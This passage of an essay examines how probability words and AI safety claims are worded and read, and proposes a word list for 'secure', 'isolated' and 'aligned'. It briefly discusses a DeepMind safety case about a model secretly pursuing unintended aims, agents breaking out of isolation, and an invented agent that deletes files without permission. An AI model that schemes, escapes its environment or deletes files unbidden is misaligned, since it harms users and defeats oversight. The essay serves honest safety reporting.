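They then checked the list against how British and Australian readers had understood the IPCC's sentences. Only 25–27% of those readers' estimates fell within the official ranges, compared with 40–50% for the new ranges, depending on the method and which of the paper's figures one uses. Random picks would land in the new ranges 25% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the higher share.

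However, Ho and colleagues only compared the same answers with different targets, so nobody in this test understood the IPCC any better. The benefit would come later, if authors chose their words from the new list. But an author who is 95% sure could then write only "very likely", which would now also cover 76%. An event with a 42% chance would be called "likely", although it would probably not happen. Few scientists would accept that, even if some readers use the word that way.

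In a second study, Ho and colleagues tested the official scales of US and British intelligence. They built a new list of probability terms from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. On average, the British analysts' readings matched the new list 79% of the time, the US scale 53% and the British Defence Intelligence scale 56%. The US scale failed at the extremes, where its ranges are narrowest. None of the analysts placed “remote chance” in the US range of 1–5%, and only 12% placed “almost certainly” in its range of 95–99%. Without those two terms, the US scale did as well as the new list. The British scale did well at the extremes but badly in between. Of the analysts, 96% placed “almost certain” in its range of 90% and above, but only 24% placed “probably” in its range of 55–70%. The groups were small, but these professionals used such words at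 work. If a developer calls a catastrophe “very unlikely” and means one in a thousand, the public will probably not guess that figure.

### A link, a pop-up or a bracket

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four formats, including ways of showing readers a definition that the 24-country study did not test. It used sentences from US intelligence reports and the seven-band scale of ICD 203. The 924 participants, over half of them Australian, gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers meant. The main measure was how much a reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes “very unlikely” to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

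| Format | Average overlap | Best estimate in range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of people with the link clicked it, and they opened the table for an average of two sentences out of eight. About as many people used the pop-up, but they used it more often. Excluding people who never used these aids raises the overlap to 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up, still well below the overlap for the brackets. Most people who looked up a definition did so for only some of the sentences and relied on their own sense of the word for the rest.

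Readers' estimates change a lot when a report prints a probability word's numerical range every time the word appears, but only slightly when the range is given in an appendix. AI developers who define “low” in a glossary at the back of a system card would be using the less effective method.

This experiment measured whether people understood what the authors meant, which is easier to change than what people believe. Participants who saw the numbers in brackets could copy them. None of these studies checked whether readers remembered the range a week later or made different decisions because of it. The FDA's food disclaimers are a reason for caution, since shoppers could understand them without expecting less from the product.

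Even readers who saw only the words did much better here than the IPCC's readers, although the two scales' official ranges are about equally wide on average. The intelligence scale is closer to ordinary usage. Wintle and colleagues also recruited people who had signed up to hear about a research project, and these volunteers may have been more comfortable with numbers than the general public.

### Ranges that overlap

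The IPCC's ranges also contain one another. “Likely” covers everything above 66%, so an event with a 95% chance is both “likely” and “very likely”. Authors can choose the broader term to be cautious, but many readers will assume they would have written “very likely” if they could. Those readers will take “likely” to mean 66–90%, which is narrower than its definition. ICD 203 avoids this problem because its bands overlap only at their boundaries.

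How authors print a range matters too. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers gave less cautious estimates when they saw both ends of the range, as in “66–100%”, than when they saw only “>66%”. Printing both ends takes little effort because it requires no new scale or research.

At an IPCC meeting in February 2016, Budescu recommended ranges that do not overlap and are closer to ordinary usage, with numbers beside every term. He also recommended letting authors print a narrower range when they were sure enough, such as “likely (65–75%)”. The 2009 experiment supports printing narrower ranges, because readers who saw them gave narrower ranges themselves. The IPCC still kept its framework for the sixth assessment.

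The IPCC says more than six hundred experts met in Paris in December 2025 to start drafting its seventh assessment report. It does not appear to have issued new guidance on uncertainty for that report. The first report of the current cycle, on cities, is due in March 2027 (IPCC, 2025), so researchers can't yet test how readers interpret its wording.

### Why “unlikely” does worse

Readers disagree more about negative terms than positive ones. In the 2019 experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 percentage points for “unlikely” and “very unlikely”, and 13 for “likely” and “very likely”. Wintle and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, so they get less practice judging what “unlikely” should mean.

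Negative terms such as “unlikely” also draw attention to reasons an outcome might not happen, an effect that tables of probabilities do not cover. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read about an outcome that was either “unlikely” or had “a small possibility”. They gave the two phrases similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average. But when asked to complete a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who read “unlikely” chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read “a small possibility”.

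Readers also drew different conclusions about the scientists depending on the wording. When a scientist in an imagined television discussion called a temperature rise “unlikely”, 48% of participants thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was “a small possibility” of it. In another experiment, participants estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with an IPCC projection about warming of 3°C.

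| Wording | Scientists thought to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

A reader could therefore learn the correct probability from “unlikely” and still conclude that the experts were divided. This effect disappeared for some projections, especially when the projected warming was greater than people had expected. The wording did not affect how worried people were in this experiment, though it did in a later one.

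Juanchich and colleagues recommend “a small probability” rather than “unlikely” for hazards that people should prepare for. They cite an earlier computer-game study in which players were less willing to evacuate an area when a landslide was described as “unlikely” than when it was described as having “a small probability”. They accept “unlikely” where the writer wants readers to disregard a claim, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. By that advice, a developer who wants customers to keep backups should write that an agent has “a small probability” of deleting their files, even if “unlikely” conveys the same probability.

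### Language models as readers and writers

AI models now write many of the sentences in which people read these words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They put “possible” at about 51%, compared with 37% in a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people, though people disagree widely about that word.

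The models tended to give higher numbers than people did, except for fixed points such as “impossible” and “even chance”. If a model writes that side effects are “unlikely”, a patient will probably imagine a smaller chance than the model would assign to the word. The gap was about two points wider for negative words than for positive ones, which could be due to chance.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, while four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A developer could easily run this test before letting a model describe risks to customers, but a model can pass it and still be wrong about the risks.

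*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a summary of how people understand common expressions of uncertainty to choose the phrase that matches the model's confidence, much as Ho and colleagues built their list from ordinary usage.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?*, instead collect a model's answers that contain words such as “likely”, check which are correct, and give each word the value that best predicts correctness. Even with the values people ordinarily give them, the words predicted correct answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance, so a user who trusted the model's more confident answers would have been misled.

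Values fitted in this way differ between models, and few users would look them up in a table. But software can add the fitted number after each use of the word, which is the format that worked best with human readers.

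## Proposals for AI safety claims, and a worked word list

A number beside a word helps readers understand what the writer meant, but it doesn't show that the writer had good grounds for using it. Three proposals from 2026 concern those grounds. The first would require authors to supply the material needed to repeat their tests. The second sets rules for how researchers do and report their work, and the third calls for developers to give an argument that connects their test results to their claim. None of them contains a list of restricted words, but they supply most of what such a list would need.

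### Evidence for five types of claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for one of the main machine learning conferences. The rule would apply to papers that use a score to argue that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release, but would exempt papers that only report the score.

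| Type of claim | Example | Evidence the authors must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark | Prompts, judging method, model version, scoring rules |
| Gain in alignment | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers in training, test software, the original model |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, range of the tests |
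| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, the raters' qualifications, scoring criteria |

With this evidence, another laboratory could repeat the refusal tests and might get a different number. The risk summary is harder to check, because two laboratories could follow the same method, get the same results and still disagree about whether the risk is “low”, unless the scoring criteria define that word.

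Some of the evidence would help attackers, so authors could show it in confidence to a panel of unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. If even that were too dangerous, the claim could stay in the paper as background, but the authors could not rely on it to say that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. This arrangement resembles a controlled vocabulary, because what authors may write depends on who has seen their evidence. At first, the panel would review at most five papers in each conference cycle.

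Authors would also have to state which version they tested and whether they tested it offline or in live use. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to check that an "offline" environment was offline. Anthropic could have sincerely described its misconfigured tests as offline. The proposal also covers only conference papers, so a developer could still make the same claim on a product page without supplying the required information.

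The proposal includes an invented submission with the claim that training “reduces refusal-rate” on a set of weapons questions from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. Readers can spot the mistake because the claim includes the figures. They could not have spotted it if the submission had used only the phrase “greatly affects safety”.

### Norms for researchers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, one of which requires researchers to match the strength of every claim to measured support or a formal proof. The requirements increase with the stakes. A researcher exploring an idea mainly has to label conjectures and record uncertainties, while a claim used to justify releasing a model must meet all eight principles. Reviewers score each principle from 0 to 2 based on what they can verify in the paper and its linked materials.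 The code is meant to let outsiders reconstruct and contest a claim, and it does not certify that a system is safe.

Navaie tried some related measures on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person did the coding, and with so few papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Even so, a rule that only made researchers add caveats would probably change little, because most already do.

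The code defines its own eighth principle in two different ways, so a researcher could fulfil every duty it lists and still score badly. In the list of duties, the principle is “epistemic hygiene”, which includes practices such as appointing a devil's advocate. In the scoring table, it is “decision relevance”, which involves stating what a result does and does not imply and what would change it.

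*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), published on the author's own website, gives a document one mark for how completely it states and supports a claim, and a separate rating for how far outsiders can trust the evidence. This separation is useful because a developer can write a very thorough claim based on tests that nobody else has seen.

### Claim, argument and evidence

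A safety case connects evidence to a claim by an argument. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. Suppose a shop wants to show that its customer-service chatbot cannot overpay people:

- Claim: the chatbot cannot refund any customer more than £100.
- Evidence: testers tried 200 times to get a larger refund, and the payment system refused every time.
- Argument: the chatbot can move money only through the payment system, which enforces the limit itself. Nothing a customer persuades the chatbot to write can change that limit.

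By the 3/n rule, the 200 refusals alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The argument gives a reason to expect that the next attempt will fail too, and critics can use it to look for gaps. For example, the claim would be false, even with accurate evidence, if the chatbot could also issue gift vouchers or if a customer could ask for £90 five times.

Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, calls for a thorough search for defeaters. One method is to write a countercase, a full argument that the claim is false.

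Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers often use the term "safety case" without following the method. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that developers begin the case when the model is finished, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, rather than because no planes crashed in tests.

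By that standard, a developer who calls a model “aligned” should explain how it chose the training data and methods, as well as report an audit score. This is good advice, but the explanation will support the claim less than a similar one would for an engine. Developers understand much less about how their design decisions determine what a model does, so the claim has to depend more on test results.

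Google DeepMind has published a real example for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that the model would need both a top human's skill at acting unnoticed and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed it lacked at least one of these. If the harm does require both, lacking either is enough to rule it out.

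Six outsiders then spent about four person-months reviewing this safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the safety case's clear structure but doubts that severe harm requires such stealth. One of its examples is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which passed the ordinary checks and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anybody hiding anything. Its other example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers count as severe.

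The reviewers had to supply that figure because DeepMind's safety case did not define “severe harm”. It also didn't explain whether “internal deployment” meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It didn't state when it would stop being valid, although DeepMind was presumably working to improve some of the abilities it assumed the model lacked. The reviewers could follow the argument and still not know exactly what DeepMind was claiming. A developer who writes a safety case therefore still needs to define its terms.

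### A word list for “secure”, “isolated” and “aligned”

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked shared terminology ninth among the ten most cost-effective projects in AI security. Its importance score was modest, averaging about 15 points on a scale where the top rating was worth 100 and the next 10. Fewer than a quarter of the raters could therefore have given it the top rating. It ranked well because the experts thought it would take little effort for the benefit. Gekker and colleagues warn against standardising terms too early, and suggest testing whether new definitions improve understanding.

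A small list that a developer could try and then revise fits that advice. The one below is an illustration, which no developer has adopted or tested. It has a permitted sentence for each word:

- [System and version] was secure against [attacker] trying to [cause harm] when [who] tried [method], ending on [date], with [result]. Not covered: [gaps].
- [Environment and model version] was isolated from [networks or systems] when [who] tried [method] on [date], with [result]. Not covered: [gaps].
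- [Model version] was aligned with [written rule] in [number] of [number] situations when [who] used [method] on [date]. Not covered: [gaps].

| | Secure | Isolated | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence | An attack by people who did not build the system, with their hours recorded and no serious finding left unfixed | A check of every connection since the last change of settings, and an attempt by the model itself to get out | A published rule, results from varied situations with and without signs of a test, and the grader's error rate |
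| Permission ends when | The version changes, an attack succeeds, someone reports a relevant flaw, or six months pass | Anyone changes the settings, a stronger model goes in, or staff see contact they cannot explain | Developers retrain the model or change its standing instructions, or users report more failures than the tests found |
| Fallback | “Designed to resist [attack]; not tested by outsiders” | “Designed to have no access to [network]; break-out not tested” | “Trained to follow [rule]; not tested” |

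The prepositions make claims more specific, because a writer has to name an attacker to complete “secure against” and a rule to complete “aligned with”. The past tense keeps readers from mistaking a test result from March for a description of the system today.

The minimum evidence for “isolated” includes both configuration and test results. The fallback wording describes only the design and, like every fallback, includes a statement of what has not been tested.

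The rules apply to headings, internal documents and prompts for models as well as to advertising. They also apply to any other word or picture that readers would take to mean the same thing as a restricted word.

### One release note, rewritten

Suppose a company announces an office agent called Tern 3:

> Tern 3 is our most aligned agent yet. It runs in a secure, isolated environment, so your files stay private.

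The company has checked its network settings but has never let the agent try to break out, so the list does not allow it to write “isolated”. It has also never run its alignment test on an older version. The new note reads:

> Tern 3.0 is designed to have no internet access except through our package service. On 4 May 2026 two of our engineers tried every other connection and found none open. Nobody has tested whether the agent can break out. Its file storage was secure against outsiders without an account when Norfell, a firm we paid, attacked it for 80 hours, ending on 8 May. Norfell read no customer's files, but it did not test stolen passwords or our own staff's access. In tests we ran from 11 to 15 May, Tern 3.0 was aligned with our rule against deleting files without permission in 588 of 600 situations and broke it in the other 12. We tested no other rules.

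| Old wording | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| “Most aligned agent yet” | One named rule and how often the agent broke it | A comparison with older versions, which had no evidence behind it |
| “Secure” | Who attacked the storage, for how long and what they left out | A word that seemed to cover stolen passwords and dishonest staff |
| “Isolated” | The exception for packages, and a warning that nobody tested a break-out | Reassurance that the company could not support |
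| “Your files stay private” | Facts about one kind of attack | A simple answer to what most customers want to know |

The agent broke the deletion rule in 2% of situations. Allowing for chance, the true rate in situations like these is probably between about 1% and 3.5%. A customer who reads those figures will keep backups, but might not after reading only “most aligned agent yet”. The 80-hour attack is weaker evidence than it seems, because by the 3/n rule it could not rule out one success every 27 hours.

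### Objections to the list

People can fill in a form without learning anything. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan, which found that drawing up the aircraft's safety case had become “essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise”. Feakins and colleagues call the result “paper safety”. Templates, such as those in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), save work but also make it easier to complete a safety case in this way.

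Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that consulting several experts and combining their views by a formal method increases confidence in a safety analysis. The analysis may not deserve that confidence. In another paper from the same year, they use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people even when it shouldn't. Work of this kind has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it gives almost no evidence about whether a system is safe, but the people who did it will probably feel safer.

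The list is open to this, and people could easily start signing the “who checked” entry without checking anything. A developer can look for the problem by counting how often reviewers refuse a word. If they have approved 200 requests in a row, either the writers are very careful or the reviewers would approve anything. The developer could find out which by mixing in a few claims it knows are false.

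Paying someone to argue against a safety case also helps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares a developer who writes its own safety case to one side in a court case, whose bias does little harm if an opponent answers it. Navaie suggests spot audits and independent checks of randomly chosen claims, so that writers can't predict which claims will be checked.

New vague words are harder to deal with. A company barred from writing “isolated” can write “ring-fenced” instead, and no list will contain every synonym. A rule based on readers' inferences covers “ring-fenced”, but someone has to judge what readers infer. The practical answer is to show doubtful phrases to a few dozen outside readers and restrict any that most of them take to mean “isolated”. This is slow and will miss some phrases, so the list would reduce substitution but not end it.

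A company could also say nothing about whether its system is secure, isolated or aligned. Every release note should therefore have an entry for each of the three words, even if the entry is only “not tested”. A developer can require this of its own staff but not of its rivals, and a company that admits to gaps may lose customers to one that doesn't disclose them. Large customers could require all three entries as a condition of purchase.

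Many people won't read the new Tern note, which is nearly six times as long as the old one. Gekker and colleagues recommend layered explanations, with one version for the public and another for specialists. The short version here could be: “Outsiders failed to reach stored files in an 80-hour test. Nobody has tested whether the agent can break out. It sometimes deletes files without permission.” This omits the dates and the testers' name but keeps the worst news. Shortening the note to “Outsiders failed to reach stored files” would defeat its purpose, so the list should require every version to keep the limits next to the claim.

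The list should restrict only reassurances, because needing permission to write “not secure” would slow down warnings. Anyone may report that a model has reached the internet, and that report immediately suspends the use of “isolated” until new evidence supports it. Some reports will be false, and a product page will then go without an accurate word for a few days, but that is a minor harm. “We have no evidence of a breach” counts as a reassurance, so the writer would have to describe the search for one.

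Somebody also has to rule on disputed cases. The product team has an obvious reason to be lenient. An internal safety team is better, though it answers to the same managers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the past five years, but they admit that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the developers.

Navaie's procedure for deciding which research materials to withhold would also suit disputes about restricted words. Named people sign each decision, and appeals go to a new committee, at least half of whose members did not serve on the original committee. This would be excessive for an ordinary release note, where one named person outside the product team could decide, with appeals to outsiders only for claims that customers or regulators rely on.

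### How a developer could test the list

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. *Ethical Assurance* attributes this partly to their use in industries where accidents are severe but rare, which makes good statistics hard to collect. A trial of the word list can avoid this problem by scoring claims against tests instead of waiting for accidents.

A developer with many product teams could randomly assign half of them to use the list for a year, while the others write as before. It should randomise teams rather than products, because a writer who has learned the list for one product will remember it when writing about the next. In both groups, writers would privately record how likely they think each system is to pass a fixed test, such as 40 hours of attack by outsiders. Comparing these estimates with the test results would show whether the list improves the writers' judgement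 or only their wording.

Outside testers would then attack every system without reading anything written about it. They must include systems with no claim, because otherwise nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio or tell whether writers had stopped making claims about sound systems.

Meanwhile, outside readers, both administrators and ordinary customers, would each read one release note. They would answer questions such as whether the agent can reach the internet, what nobody tested, and how likely the system is to survive the 40-hour attack. They would also decide whether to let the agent handle a payroll. The developer could then measure overstatement by comparing the readers' estimates with the results. If readers of the old notes expect 90% of “secure” systems to pass and 60% do, the overstatement is 30 percentage points. If readers of the new notes expect 85% to pass and 80% do, it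 is 5 points.

The developer should decide in advance what would count as failure. The list would fail if writers used “secure” more accurately but readers came to expect from “hardened” systems what they had once expected from “secure” ones. It would fail too if writers made half as many claims about equally sound systems, because the gain in accuracy would have come from saying less. The developer should also record how long staff take to publish a warning after the first sign of trouble.

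A large improvement would be fairly easy to detect. If the share of “secure” systems that pass rose from 60% to 91%, as under the strict rule in the invented table at the start, testing about 30 labelled systems in each group would give a good chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 in each group. At 40 hours per system, that means 28,000 hours of testing, or about sixteen years of work for one person, not counting the systems without labels. Systems from the same team also tend to resemble one another, so even more systems would be needed.

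“Isolated” is therefore the best word to start with, since an engineer can easily check the network settings of hundreds of environments, although testers would still have to limit break-out attempts to a random sample. “Aligned” should come last. Testers can score whether a model followed one written rule, but a trial of this size would reveal almost nothing about the rare, severe failures that people often have in mind when they use the word.
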